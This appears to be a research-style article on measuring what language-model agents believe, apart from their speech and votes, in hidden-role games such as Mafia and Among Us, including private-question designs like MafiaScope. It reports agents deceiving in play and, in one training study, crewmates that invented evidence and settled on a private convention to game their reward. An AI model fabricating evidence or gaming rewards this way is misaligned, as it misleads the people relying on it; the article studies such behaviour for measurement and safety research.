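# Measuring what language-model agents believe, apart from what they say, in multi-agent games

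## Hidden-role games and why public moves reveal little about an agent's beliefs

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts on the text it receives, for example as a player in a game. Since about 2023, researchers have had groups of these agents play hidden-role games such as Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us, in which some players secretly belong to a minority team and the others must identify them. The games are useful for studying deception and social reasoning because the program that runs them records every secret. But agents speak, vote and move in order to win, so their public acts are weak evidence of what they believe. Some researchers therefore measure beliefs separately, by questioning a copy of the agent in private or by reading the numbers the model computes internally, and keep the results out of the game.

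### Agents and games

An agent acts on a text called its *context*, which holds the instructions, the history of the game and the agent's own past messages. A standard model has no other memory of what has happened. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), a murder-mystery game for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each context contained the rules, then the player's previous turns, then a request for an action or a statement. When a game grew too long for the GPT-3 models, O'Gara replaced the earliest turns with an ellipsis, and the agent continued without them.

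*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) outlines how a language model uses its context to predict the next word. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A long series of layers then updates each list, using information from the tokens before it. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. These lists are called the model's *activations*. Researchers who run the model on their own machines can record and even edit its activations, a kind of access they don't have with human players.

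Mafia is the simplest of the common games to describe. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, 2026) uses a seven-player version with two Mafia, one Doctor and four Villagers. The program that runs the game, called the *engine*, assigns the roles secretly and records them as the *ground truth*. The two Mafia know each other's roles, while the other five players know only their own. Each night the Mafia kill one player, unless the Doctor has chosen to protect that player. Each day the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate someone. Under the usual rules, the town (the Doctor and Villagers) wins by eliminating both Mafia, and the Mafia win once they make up half of the surviving players.

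Werewolf is the same game as Mafia, with werewolves in place of the Mafia. Among Us adds a map and a list of tasks. Crewmates can win by finishing the tasks or by ejecting the impostors, and players see only what happens in the room they are in. In the version of The Chameleon described in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025), everyone except the chameleon knows a secret word. Each player says a single word in turn, then the players vote, and a chameleon who loses the vote can still win by guessing the secret word.

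To play any of these games well, an agent needs both *first-order beliefs*, which are about the game ("Casey is Mafia"), and *second-order beliefs*, which are about what other players believe ("Casey suspects me"). Second-order beliefs matter most to the Mafia, whose survival depends on knowing who suspects them. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the general ability to attribute mental states to others and predict behaviour from them. In *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nguyen (2025) found mixed evidence of this ability in language models, which match people on some standard tests but do poorly on simple variations of them.

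### How much a vote can carry

A vote is the clearest public act in Mafia, but it can reveal only part of what a player believes about who is Mafia. At the start of a seven-player game with two Mafia, a villager faces six other players, so there are 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 possible Mafia pairs. If all are equally likely, singling out one pair takes log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A vote names one of six players, so it can carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits.

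In practice, a vote carries less information. Suppose the villager has settled on one of the 15 possible pairs and votes for one of its two members. Five pairs include that player, so an observer who trusts the vote completely still has five possible pairs left and has learned log₂(15/5) ≈ 1.6 bits.

That calculation assumes the villager is certain, but a villager can be more or less confident, and a vote doesn't show how much. Exactly two of the six other players are Mafia, so the probabilities a villager assigns to them must add up to 200%. One villager might put Casey at 95% and each of the other five at 21%. Another might put Casey at 35% and each of the others at 33%. Both vote for Casey. A third villager, who puts everyone at one in three and picks a name at random, may also vote for Casey.

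Real models may guess in this way. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) uses a four-player version of Mafia in which, during the night, the mafioso always kills a villager and a detective always learns who the mafioso is. The surviving villager must then decide which of the other two players to believe. Over 14,000 games with ten models, villagers running on Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while those running on Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. A single correct vote doesn't show whether the villager worked out who the mafioso was or guessed. Success rates over many games distinguish the two models, but they measure average play and don't show what an agent believed at a particular moment.

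In one sample game, a player's vote contradicts its public message. The detective, Diana, announces that Bob is the mafioso. Alice, a villager running on Claude Sonnet 4, questions the claim but ends the discussion by saying it leans towards believing Diana. Alice then votes to arrest Diana, and the Mafia win. The transcript doesn't show why Alice voted this way. It may have changed its mind after the message, or confused whom it trusted with whom it was voting against, or its message may never have matched what it believed.

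O'Gara's older results raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Some players in *Hoodwinked* witnessed the murder, so their context named the killer. With GPT-3 Curie, these eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion but only 70% of the time after one. The killer's denials may have changed what some eyewitnesses believed, or the eyewitnesses may have still believed what they saw but voted otherwise. Eyewitnesses running on GPT-3.5 voted correctly every time, so the effect may have been specific to the weaker model, but vote counts alone can't show what the eyewitnesses believed with either model.

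### When a vote only follows the crowd

Votes reveal even less about what players believe when they vote publicly, one after another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews economists' work on this general problem since 1992. Its central concept is the *information cascade*, in which a person's best action no longer depends on their private information because earlier people's actions outweigh it. Later observers therefore learn nothing from that action.

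Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, state the condition in a convenient form, which carries over to a yes-or-no vote on whether Casey is Mafia. Let *b* be the probability of guilt that anyone can work out from the votes so far. Each voter also holds a private clue, which points the right way with probability *q*, somewhere above one half. A voter whose clue points to innocence should, by Bayes' rule, put the probability of Casey's guilt at

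*b*(1 − *q*) / [*b*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *b*)*q*].

This is greater than one half exactly when *b* > *q*, so in that range the voter condemns Casey even if the clue points to innocence. By the same reasoning, when *b* < 1 − *q* the voter acquits whatever the clue. In both ranges the vote reveals nothing about the clue. When *b* is between 1 − *q* and *q*, the voter follows the clue, so the vote reveals it.

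This can happen after only two votes. Let *q* be 0.7, let the public start at even odds, and call the first three voters Ann, Bob and Carol, as Bikhchandani and colleagues do. Ann votes guilty, which reveals Ann's clue and moves *b* to 0.7. Bob also votes guilty, and *b* rises to about 0.84. (With a contrary clue, Bob would have been exactly undecided; Arghal and colleagues assume that an undecided voter follows the clue.) Carol now votes guilty whatever the clue, although Carol's own probability of Casey's guilt is 0.93 if the clue agrees with the earlier votes and 0.70 if it does not. Everyone after Carol is in the same position, so a unanimous vote may reflect only two clues.

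The theory assumes that voters reason by Bayes' rule and all want the right answer, but the Mafia want a wrong one, and a Mafia member who votes early can start a cascade on purpose. Secret ballots, which Costa and Vicente used, stop votes from cascading, though players still hear one another's arguments in sequence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tests whether language models herd as the theory's rational voters do, though outside hidden-role games. Agents chose in turn from a shared catalogue and saw how many earlier agents had recommended each item, while a control group chose independently. The paper concludes that such agents are prone to herding. When an agent goes along with a vote, its choice may therefore reveal little more than what earlier agents did.

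### Speech chosen for its effect

In discussion, a player can give details that a vote leaves out, such as the names of two suspects, the odds for each and the reasons. But players also choose their words for their effect on listeners, and players on the minority team aim to mislead.

Checking claims against the ground truth detects deception only when the deceiver says something false. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, each with four to eight players, all copies of Llama 3.2. They sorted deceptive utterances into falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out a relevant fact) and equivocation (vague or noncommittal talk that misleads while remaining technically true). Equivocation made up 91.2%, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%; the rest was unclassifiable.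 In a typical equivocation, a player says it was somewhere near Storage earlier and had no clear view of what happened, which leaves very little to mark true or false.

The same study found that about 98% of all utterances were directives, such as a proposal to check a certain room. Impostors asserted a fact in only 1.7% of their utterances and crewmates in only 0.5%. Equivocation increased as the group ejected more players, but no form of deception predicted who won.

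These percentages need some care because they describe a single model, and another model, Google's Gemini, assigned the labels. Gemini's deception labels matched those of human coders for 86% of a sample of 50 utterances, better than the 73% on which the two humans agreed with each other. Its labels for directives and assertions were less consistent, with three runs giving identical labels for only 40.9% of utterances. The deception scheme also has no label for honest vagueness, so a sincere but hesitant remark could have been labeled as equivocation. An impostor who hedges to stay safe and a crewmate who hedges out of real uncertainty can produce the same sentence, and a coder who has only the sentence cannot tell them apart.

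Agents' speech can still reveal some of what they know. In The Chameleon, the players who know the secret word have to hint at it without revealing it, and models are bad at this. In four-player games with 16 possible words, Karabag and colleagues found that GPT-5 players voted out a GPT-5 chameleon 64% of the time but won no games, because the chameleon worked out the word from their hints. If they had ignored the secret word and voted for a fixed seat, they would have caught the chameleon one time in four and it would have guessed wrong 15 times in 16, for a win rate of 23%. The hints revealed a fact that all of these players shared, but they help little in determining whom each player suspected.

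### What "belief" can mean

If public moves reveal too little about an agent's beliefs, a study needs another way to measure them. It also has to define "belief", because researchers use the word for three different things.

An agent's "belief" can mean three things. A *belief report* is the agent's answer to a *private question*, asked in a separate call that no other player sees and that never enters the context the agent plays from. Karpov, whose MafiaScope system works this way, makes no philosophical claim for these answers and treats them as reports that can be checked for accuracy and predictive value. A *decoded belief* is what an *activation probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations, reads from the agent's internal numbers. A belief can also be a state that guides action, such as whatever makes the agent vote for Casey and would make it vote differently if it changed. These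 three can differ. For example, a probe may recover a fact from activations that the model never uses, and an agent may report a suspicion that has no influence on its vote.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Their examples are mostly plain facts about cities and numbers, but the standards are easy to apply to Mafia.

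A measure is *accurate* if it is correct on questions the model should be able to answer. A Mafia member's context names its partner, so a sound measure of that agent's beliefs should show near certainty about the partner's role. A villager's wrong guess on the first day doesn't count against the measure or the model, because the villager had no evidence. High accuracy can mislead, because other properties may coincide with truth in the cases tested. In games where the town guesses well, a probe that detected "most players suspect Casey" would score nearly as well as one that detected "Casey is Mafia". Herrmann and Levinstein found such a failure when they retested an earlier probe for true and false sentences. It had scored above 80% on common facts, but fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not".

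*Coherence* means that the beliefs stay consistent under rewording and logical combination. An agent that gives "Casey is Mafia" a 70% probability should give "Casey is not Mafia" about 30% and "Casey and Logan are both Mafia" no more than 70%. A villager who gives each of six other players a 60% chance of being Mafia is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 3.6 and there are only two Mafia. A researcher can run these checks without knowing anyone's role. But a good cover story is also coherent, so coherence cannot show that a representation tracks what the agent takes to be true.

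*Uniformity* means that one decoding method works across subjects. A probe trained on "Casey is Mafia" should also work for other players and later rounds, and ideally for "Casey is the Doctor" or for a game of Werewolf. Without uniformity, a researcher can read beliefs only where the answers are already known. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work in which the pattern that separates true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated sentences.

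*Use* means that the model draws on the representation when it produces its output. To test this, a researcher can edit the activations so that the model represents "Casey is Mafia" as false, and see whether a villager stops voting for Casey. This is difficult because what an agent does with a belief depends on what it wants. Believing that Casey is Mafia leads a villager to vote for Casey, but leads Casey's Mafia partner to avoid doing so. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that no comprehensive test of use exists. They also leave open how a model's beliefs should fit together over time, which matters a good deal in a game where players keep getting new evidence.

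### Do models have beliefs at all?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to talk about a language model's beliefs, because a model only predicts the next token and so cannot really believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in the process. A model trained to predict text might also come to track the truth, and whether it does is an empirical question.

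In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to argue models out of five basic propositions, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They offered no evidence, only social pressure and general scepticism about knowledge. Some models agreed that Barcelona was the capital after the researchers called them friends and said that friends trust each other. Models from February 2026 held out longer than those from October 2025, but the researchers still got them to abandon their commitments in some conversations. They say this does not prove that models have no core beliefs. A Mafia discussion consists largely of pressure, so an agent whose stated view shifts after an accusation may have learned something or may simply have given in.

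In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When the persona was more theatrical, such as a secret agent guarding a bunker, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always got it to give its real identity. They conclude that some prompts change what a model believes, while others only give it a role to play. The instruction "You are Mafia" could do either. For many purposes, a study of games can tolerate this ambiguity, because its questions concern facts inside the game, which the engine fixes and a model can track even while playing a role. The ambiguity is a serious problem, though, for generalising from lies told in Mafia to lies told in earnest.

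The best evidence for describing language models as having beliefs comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder count a system as having beliefs if assuming so predicts its behaviour well. They took transcripts of Werewolf games, showed a model what one non-werewolf player would have seen, and collected 16 different responses (probability estimates, ratings, voting decisions and bets) about whether a certain player was the werewolf. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the others. They did the same for a medical and a scientific task. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time (chance is 50%) for highly capable models, and did much worse for weak models.

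This is good reason to think that "how strongly does this agent suspect Casey?" has an answer, at least for a strong model, but it isn't enough for a study of live play. The models in the experiment read other players' games from the uninformed side and had nothing to hide. Smolin and Wilder also grant that a sceptic could accept all their numbers and still not call what they measured "belief". They also had two models reason several times about the same case and asked for a probability after each passage of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with the particular passage. The belief therefore depends on the context as well as the model, so finding out what an agent in a game thinks requires questioning a copy of the model that has read everything the agent has read and written, rather than a fresh copy.

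### Three comparisons

Once a study has a measure of belief, it can set that measure beside three other things.

Comparing belief with *truth* shows how well the agent understands the game. The engine supplies the correct answers for first-order beliefs. Second-order beliefs are harder to grade because the engine doesn't record, for example, whether Casey suspects Logan. Karpov solves this by asking Casey privately at the same point in the game and grading Logan's answer against Casey's.

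Comparing an agent's beliefs with its speech separates lies from mistakes. A villager and a Mafia member may accuse the same innocent player in the same words, but the villager believes the accusation and the Mafia member knows it is false. Checking the statements against the players' actual roles cannot distinguish the two, because both accusations are false.

Comparing an agent's beliefs with its actions shows whether it uses what it has inferred. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines whether agents fail to form beliefs from what they observe or fail to act on those beliefs. In its version of The Chameleon, the researchers ask a player whom it suspects in an extra message used only for measurement. The difference between what an agent does and what its measured beliefs would recommend is the *belief-action gap*, and its meaning depends on the agent's role. A villager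 who privately suspects Casey but votes for Logan has probably made a mistake, while a Mafia member who votes for a player it knows to be innocent is playing well.

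## Asking an agent in private without changing the game

Comparing an agent's beliefs with its votes makes sense only if measuring the beliefs doesn't change the votes. Experimental economists faced this problem long before language models played games. They often ask people to predict what other players will do, and in some experiments the questions changed how people played.

### What questions do to human players

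In a public-goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The group earns most if everybody contributes, but each individual earns most by contributing nothing. Rachel Croson reported in 2000 that players who had to state beliefs about the others' contributions gave less than players who did not. Wilcox and Feltovich, in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, describe a similar experiment that found no such effect. Small differences between the experiments might explain the disagreement, but Wilcox and Feltovich found none of these explanations fully satisfying.

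In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) found that asking players for their beliefs changed the play of those who could win 19 points in a round, but not of their partners, who could win at most 1. Each of the two players picks one of two options. One combination of choices gives the first player 19 points, another gives that player 1 point, and the other two give the second player 1 point. In the experiment, 132 pairs of students played 36 rounds. Forty pairs answered no questions, 46 guessed their partner's next choice without any reward, and 46 gave a probability for that choice and earned up to ten cents for accuracy.

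Rutström and Wilcox suspect that the large prize draws players towards one option almost automatically, and that a question about the partner prompts slower thinking, which weakens the pull. If impulse and deliberation favour the same option, the question should not change what players choose. This could explain why some experiments find that asking changes play and others don't, although some may have been too small to detect an effect.

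Economists usually pay people for accurate predictions, which adds another problem. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, point out that people can then use their stated beliefs as insurance. In their game, a first player can take a safe 10 points or trust a second player, who then decides whether the first player gets 14 points or 7. Before choosing, each person guesses how many of the nine others in the room would repay trust, and earns up to 15 points for a close guess. Someone who expects seven to repay it could choose to trust but guess four. If seven would repay it, guessing four earns 1.7 points less than guessing seven. If only two would, guessing four earns 3.9 points more, which helps make up for the loss from misplaced trust.

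The 2008 experiment found no sign that people did this. Blanco and colleagues compared the usual arrangement with one that paid at random for either the game or the guess, so that people couldn't use one to insure against the other. *Belief elicitation in experiments*, the version Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues published in 2010, adds that many people do hedge when the opportunity is obvious and the incentive strong, and that some others change their play because they expect hedging.

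### Why a model allows a cleaner design

A standard language model has no record of a game except its context, so a researcher can copy the context, add a question to the copy, save the answer and delete the copy. When the agent's turn comes, the model receives the original context, unchanged by the question. A human player would remember being asked.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate contexts for this reason, and cites Croson's and Blanco's work on the same problem in human subjects. The researchers gave models a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease, then gave the same details in a separate context and asked for a diagnosis. Each context needed only a short description of the patient, whereas the copy of a Mafia agent's context has to include the whole game so far.

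Rewards for accuracy are also less of a problem with models, because a researcher can ask for beliefs without offering any points. The agent then can't use its answer to hedge against a bad result in the game, but it also has no reward for answering carefully. Yamin and colleagues note that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation.

Asking in a copy of the agent's context keeps the question from changing the game, but the question can still change the answer. Rutström and Wilcox argue that people may act on beliefs they are barely aware of, and have to estimate those beliefs when someone asks. Similarly, a copy asked how likely Casey is to be Mafia may work out a probability that the playing agent never computed and would not have used.

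### Where the question can go

A researcher can learn what an agent thinks by having it write private reasoning before it speaks, in the same turn. Other players never see these notes, but the notes influence whatever the model writes after them. An agent that has to assess every player's role before speaking may notice a contradiction it would otherwise have missed, and then announce it. If the program keeps the notes in the context, they affect later turns too. Karpov lists several game-playing systems that reason about other players in this way. Such reasoning makes sense when the goal is a stronger player, but a researcher who adds it to measure beliefs changes how the agent plays.

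*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more structured version in Texas Hold'em poker. Before each move, the agent fills in a short form covering the strength of its hand, its attitude to risk, its main goal and how risky its opponents seem, then gives its move in the same response. Fixed fields are easier to compare and check than free-form notes, but the agent still fills them in before it moves. An agent that has just written "weak hand, minimise loss" therefore has those words in its context when it decides whether to fold.

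After each hand in TriEx, the agent also rates every opponent from 0 to 1 on five traits, such as aggressiveness, and the program inserts these ratings into later decision prompts. To test whether the ratings matter, Wang and colleagues changed the rating of one trait and reran the same decisions. About a quarter of the decisions changed, and almost 90% of those changes went in the expected direction. The intervention was much stronger than an ordinary update, since it would move a rating of 0.5 to about 0.92 or 0.08, while normal play moves a rating by at most 0.05 per hand. The result therefore shows that the recorded beliefs influence play, but we can infer little from it about the effect of an ordinary update. Wang and colleagues intend the ratings to have this influence because they treat them as part of how the agent decides. As a result, we can't tell from their games how the same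 agent would have played without the ratings.

Putting the belief field after the move would keep the question from affecting that move, but the model might then report whatever belief justifies what it has just done. The agent will also read the field on its next turn unless the program deletes it from the history. Asking in a separate call on a copy of the context avoids both problems, but requires an extra call for every question.

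### How MafiaScope asks

Karpov's MafiaScope is built around such separate calls. Its engine gives every public event a key made up of the round and the message's position in the public sequence, so message 7 of round 1 has the key (1, 7). An answer's key also includes the agent's seat and the question number. With these keys, a researcher can reconstruct exactly what an agent had read when it answered.

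The engine pauses the game and questions every living agent after each public message, after each private night action, and once per round. A configuration file lists the questions, limits the length of each answer, and sets whether the engine asks a question after every message or only on the agent's own turn. The default questions cover the other players' roles, a ranking of suspects, the agent's next planned action, who the agent thinks trusts or suspects it, and the other players' personalities. A question can include the answer to an earlier one.

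For each agent, the engine makes a temporary copy of the message list and adds the question. The model answers in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, and a parser extracts the names and numbers. The engine logs the raw answer as well as the parsed one, so that a researcher can later check for parsing errors. It then discards the copy and resumes the game. In outline:

```
after each public message m:
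    pause the game
    for each living agent a:
        for each question q due now:
            scratch = full_copy(a.context)
            raw     = model(scratch + q)
            key     = (m.round, m.number, a.seat, q.number)
            log(key, raw, parse(raw))
            discard scratch
    resume the game        # a.context has not changed
```

The copying step is easy to get wrong because, in many programming languages, giving a list a second name doesn't duplicate it. A question added to such a "copy" would also appear in the agent's real context and stay there for the rest of the game.

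### What can still leak

Karpov argues that asking an agent questions in private does not change the probability of any event in the game, as long as the model runs behind an interface that keeps no state between calls. Individual games will still differ, because models generate text partly at random. The condition that the interface keeps no state can fail in several ways.

In addition to a message list, many agents have tools, such as a file for notes or a searchable database of past conversations. Copying the context doesn't copy the file, so if the questioned copy writes "I suspect Casey" in its notes, the playing agent may later read it. Researchers have to copy the notes as well, or prevent the questioned copy from writing to them.

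When a model runs on the researcher's own machine, questions and game moves also share a random number generator. The generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting seed, and the program uses them to pick tokens. Each question uses up part of the sequence, so the agent's next move depends on different numbers than it would have without the question. This favours neither team, but it spoils any comparison between two games that start from the same seed. MafiaScope avoids the problem by giving question calls their own copy of the generator's state.

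Local hardware can also process several requests in one batch. The make-up of a batch can slightly change the rounding in the model's arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and this choice affects the rest of the game. MafiaScope never puts questions in the same batch as game moves, but the questions may still affect when the moves run and which other moves run alongside them.

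With a hosted model, the researcher can't see what the provider does. Extra calls might run into usage limits or be sent to different hardware. They also make each game longer, which gives the provider more time to change the model behind the same name. In Karpov's records, the Mafia won 17 of 30 games in an early batch and 31 of 32 in a later one. Karpov can't identify the cause, but lists a change in the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" as one possibility, along with other differences between the batches. Both batches included questions. If only the later one had, the questions might have seemed to cause the increase in Mafia wins.

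### Testing whether the isolation works

Karpov checked MafiaScope's isolation in two ways. First, a script searched 113,794 messages in the saved acting contexts of 471 games for text that marks the private questions, and found none. This is strong evidence against a copying mistake, which would probably have left such text in many games. But a text search can't detect an effect that leaves no text, such as a change in batching.

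A randomized comparison of 240 games could in principle detect an effect of the questions, whatever its cause. Karpov interleaved games with and without questions in one pool, so a change on the provider's side would tend to affect both groups. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with questions (70.0%) and 89 of 120 without them (74.2%), a difference of −4.2 percentage points (95% interval −15.3 to +7.1).

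The interval includes zero, so the experiment found no clear effect. It also includes a 15-point fall in the Mafia's win rate, which would be a serious distortion, so the experiment doesn't show that the two kinds of game are equivalent. To show equivalence, a researcher would have to choose the largest harmless difference, say 5 points, and collect enough games for the whole interval to lie between −5 and +5.

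A rough calculation shows how many games this would take. If the Mafia win a proportion *p* of games in both groups, a 95% interval extends 5 points either side of the observed difference when each group contains

*n* ≈ 1.96² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05²

games. With *p* = 0.72, the average in Karpov's experiment, this is about 620 games per group, or 1,240 in total. Even then, the interval would fit between −5 and +5 only if the two groups happened to have the same win rate. For an 80% chance of success when the questions truly have no effect, a study would need about 1,700 games per group.

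The win rate is also a coarse measure, because questions could lead villagers to accuse different people without changing how often their team wins. Researchers who run a model locally can use a stricter test. If they fix the seed, process one call at a time and use deterministic settings, a game with questions should match the same game without them word for word, and any difference would show that the questions had affected the game. Hosted models rarely allow this much control, so the best argument for isolation there is still that a question put to a discarded copy cannot affect the game if the provider keeps no state between calls.

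### What it costs

Questioning every agent after every message takes many model calls. In Karpov's 32-game case study, an average game needed 27 calls for the moves and another 631 for the questions, which brought the total to about 24 times that of the game alone. At roughly 540 tokens per question call, the questions used about 340,000 tokens per game. The parser could read the answers from only 68% of these calls, so each usable answer took about one and a half calls.

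A study can save money by asking fewer questions. In experiments that restarted a game from a saved point, Karpov asked only about suspicion, at a fifth of the usual cost. With the full set of questions, a large test of isolation is hard to afford, because 1,700 games would need about 1.1 million question calls.

### Feeding beliefs back on purpose

Some researchers collect beliefs to change how agents play. Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained crewmates for a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. Before the discussion and between messages, their program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for if the vote were held immediately. It records the probability the model assigns to each possible vote, so the crewmate never has to state a percentage. The answers don't affect the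 game in progress.

The answers do affect training. To improve how crewmates listen, Sarkar and colleagues penalise each one by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the real impostor. The penalty is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. To improve how they speak, the researchers add up the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the real impostor, and reward the speaker for the increase after its message. For example, if a message moves three crewmates from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.4 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.5.

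Crewmates trained with both signals won twice as often as crewmates trained by standard reinforcement learning, which rewarded only winning and completing tasks. Most of the gain came from the listening penalty, and the speaking reward added fairly little. With standard reinforcement learning, crewmates did not learn to identify the impostor. Even when they started from a model that could already do so, they soon lost the ability and voted more or less at random.

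Using these answers as a training signal is useful, but it makes them less trustworthy as a measurement. The trained crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the real impostor, because the reward depends on whether a message moves the others towards the right name, not on whether it is true. In some training runs, crewmates learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. Their measured beliefs would have been very accurate without showing any ability to weigh evidence. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's model fixed while the others learned, so that the team couldn't settle on a private convention.

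The speaking reward also creates a problem similar to the one that Blanco and colleagues described in people. Once beliefs affect the payoff, players have a reason to influence the measurement. Researchers can reduce this problem in trained agents by keeping their measurement questions out of the training reward and leaving the model unchanged while they collect the answers.

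## Wording the question and testing whether the answer can be trusted

Asking in a discarded copy keeps the question from affecting the game, but it doesn't make the answer reliable. The agent may run out of tokens, follow a hint in the wording, repeat its last answer or answer in character. A researcher has to choose a form of question that suits the study, then test whether the answers depend on the state of the game or on incidental details of the method.

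### Choosing a format

The simplest private question is to ask an agent for a player's role and a confidence, such as "Casey: Mafia, 70". Karpov asks for this about every other player, with a short reason, and accepts "Unknown" as an answer. These answers are easy to grade, but they don't always give the probability that a player is Mafia. If an agent answers "Casey: Villager, 60", the researcher can't tell how the other 40% is split between Mafia and Doctor.

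Ranking suspects requires no arithmetic from the agent, and the result is easy to compare with a vote. But a ranking always puts one player first, even when the agent suspects everyone equally, and it doesn't show how much more the agent suspects one player than another.

A full probability distribution, in which the agent gives every other player a probability of being Mafia, contains the most information, but it doesn't show which players the agent thinks are Mafia together. Suppose an agent in a seven-player game puts Casey, Logan, Drew and Gray at 50% each. It may believe the Mafia are either Casey and Logan or Drew and Gray, but the same numbers would fit a belief that they are either Casey and Drew or Logan and Gray. Asking for a probability for each of the 15 possible pairs would distinguish these beliefs, but the answer is long and gives the model many chances to make a mistake.

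With a seven-point scale, the agent reads one statement, such as "Casey is Mafia", and picks an option from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answer is a single letter, but each call covers only one player, and the labels aren't probabilities. A villager with no evidence should give Casey a one-in-three chance of being Mafia, which one agent might call "neutral" and another "lean to disagree".

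### Reading the answer from token probabilities

When an answer is a single letter, the program picks it at random according to the model's token probabilities, so most of what the model computed is missing from the text. A researcher who can see the probabilities doesn't need to sample a letter.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses this method to follow opinions in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents. One or two agents try to persuade the rest of a policy statement, such as "Voting should be mandatory in national elections", or of its opposite. After each of ten rounds, the program shows every other agent the posts it has seen and its own recent actions, and asks whether it believes the statement. The options run from A (strongly disagree) to G (strongly agree). The researchers take the model's probabilities for the seven letters, rescale them to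 add up to 1, and compute

*b* = Σ *p*ₖ (*k* − 1) / 6, for *k* = 1 to 7,

where *p*₁ is the probability of A and *p*₇ that of G. The score *b* is 0 for certain disagreement and 1 for certain agreement.

Suppose a model gives D 18%, E 36%, F 27% and G 9%, and the remaining 10% to tokens that aren't options. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so

*b* = (0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 6) / 6 ≈ 0.72.

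A sampled letter could have been any letter from D (0.50) to G (1.00). Suppose that another post changes the four rescaled probabilities to 0.1, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.15. The most likely letter is still E, but *b* has risen to 0.76. A researcher would need about 200 sampled letters before the post and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

A model split evenly between A and G has the same average score, 0.5, as one that is certain of D, so the researchers also store all seven probabilities. The method needs a provider that returns token probabilities, and it suits models that answer immediately. If a model reasons first, the letter probabilities describe its view after that one passage of reasoning, so a researcher would have to average over several passages.

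Other parts of the prompt also affect the score. In this study, each agent's instructions state its stance (for example, that it somewhat agrees with the statement) and tell it that it can update its beliefs in response to compelling arguments. The stated stance may keep the agent's answer fixed, while the line about updating encourages it to change. As a baseline, the researchers asked each model the same question with no persona, posts or network. When two persuaders argued opposite sides, average opinions ended close to this baseline, so a measured belief may depend a good deal on the model's general leanings. The equivalent baseline in Mafia would be to give the model the rules and the names without any discussion, and check whether it already favours a name or a seat.

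### Truncation, noise and leading questions

Karpov's early games limited answers to 400 tokens, which cut off 73% of the role answers. A repair program kept the complete part of each answer but couldn't fill in beliefs about players the agent had not yet reached. If agents list players in seat order, most of the missing beliefs will be about players in later seats. Raising the limit to 960 tokens ended the truncation, but other parsing failures continued.

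Sampling adds noise even when the format works, because the same question about the same state of the game can produce different answers. Karpov lists this among MafiaScope's limitations but gives no figure for it. Answers can differ often even when an agent has a clear favourite. If it names one player 70% of the time and three others 10% each, two of its answers will differ 48% of the time.

During introductions, agents have almost no evidence, but a ranking forces them to put somebody first. If the name they put first changes from one answer to the next, that may reflect their ignorance, and a researcher who asks only once at each point could mistake it for a change of mind.

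The wording can also suggest an answer. An early version of MafiaScope's question about who trusts or suspects the agent included the remark "if you suspect someone, they may sense it". Agents in these games predicted suspicion from others more often than the others reported it, and the remark might have caused this. Karpov therefore recorded two sets of five games that differed only in whether the question included the remark. Agents overpredicted suspicion by a factor of 1.58 with it (95% interval 1.46 to 1.77) and 1.48 without it (1.39 to 1.61). The remark didn't create the effect, but five games per version are too few to tell whether it made the overprediction larger.

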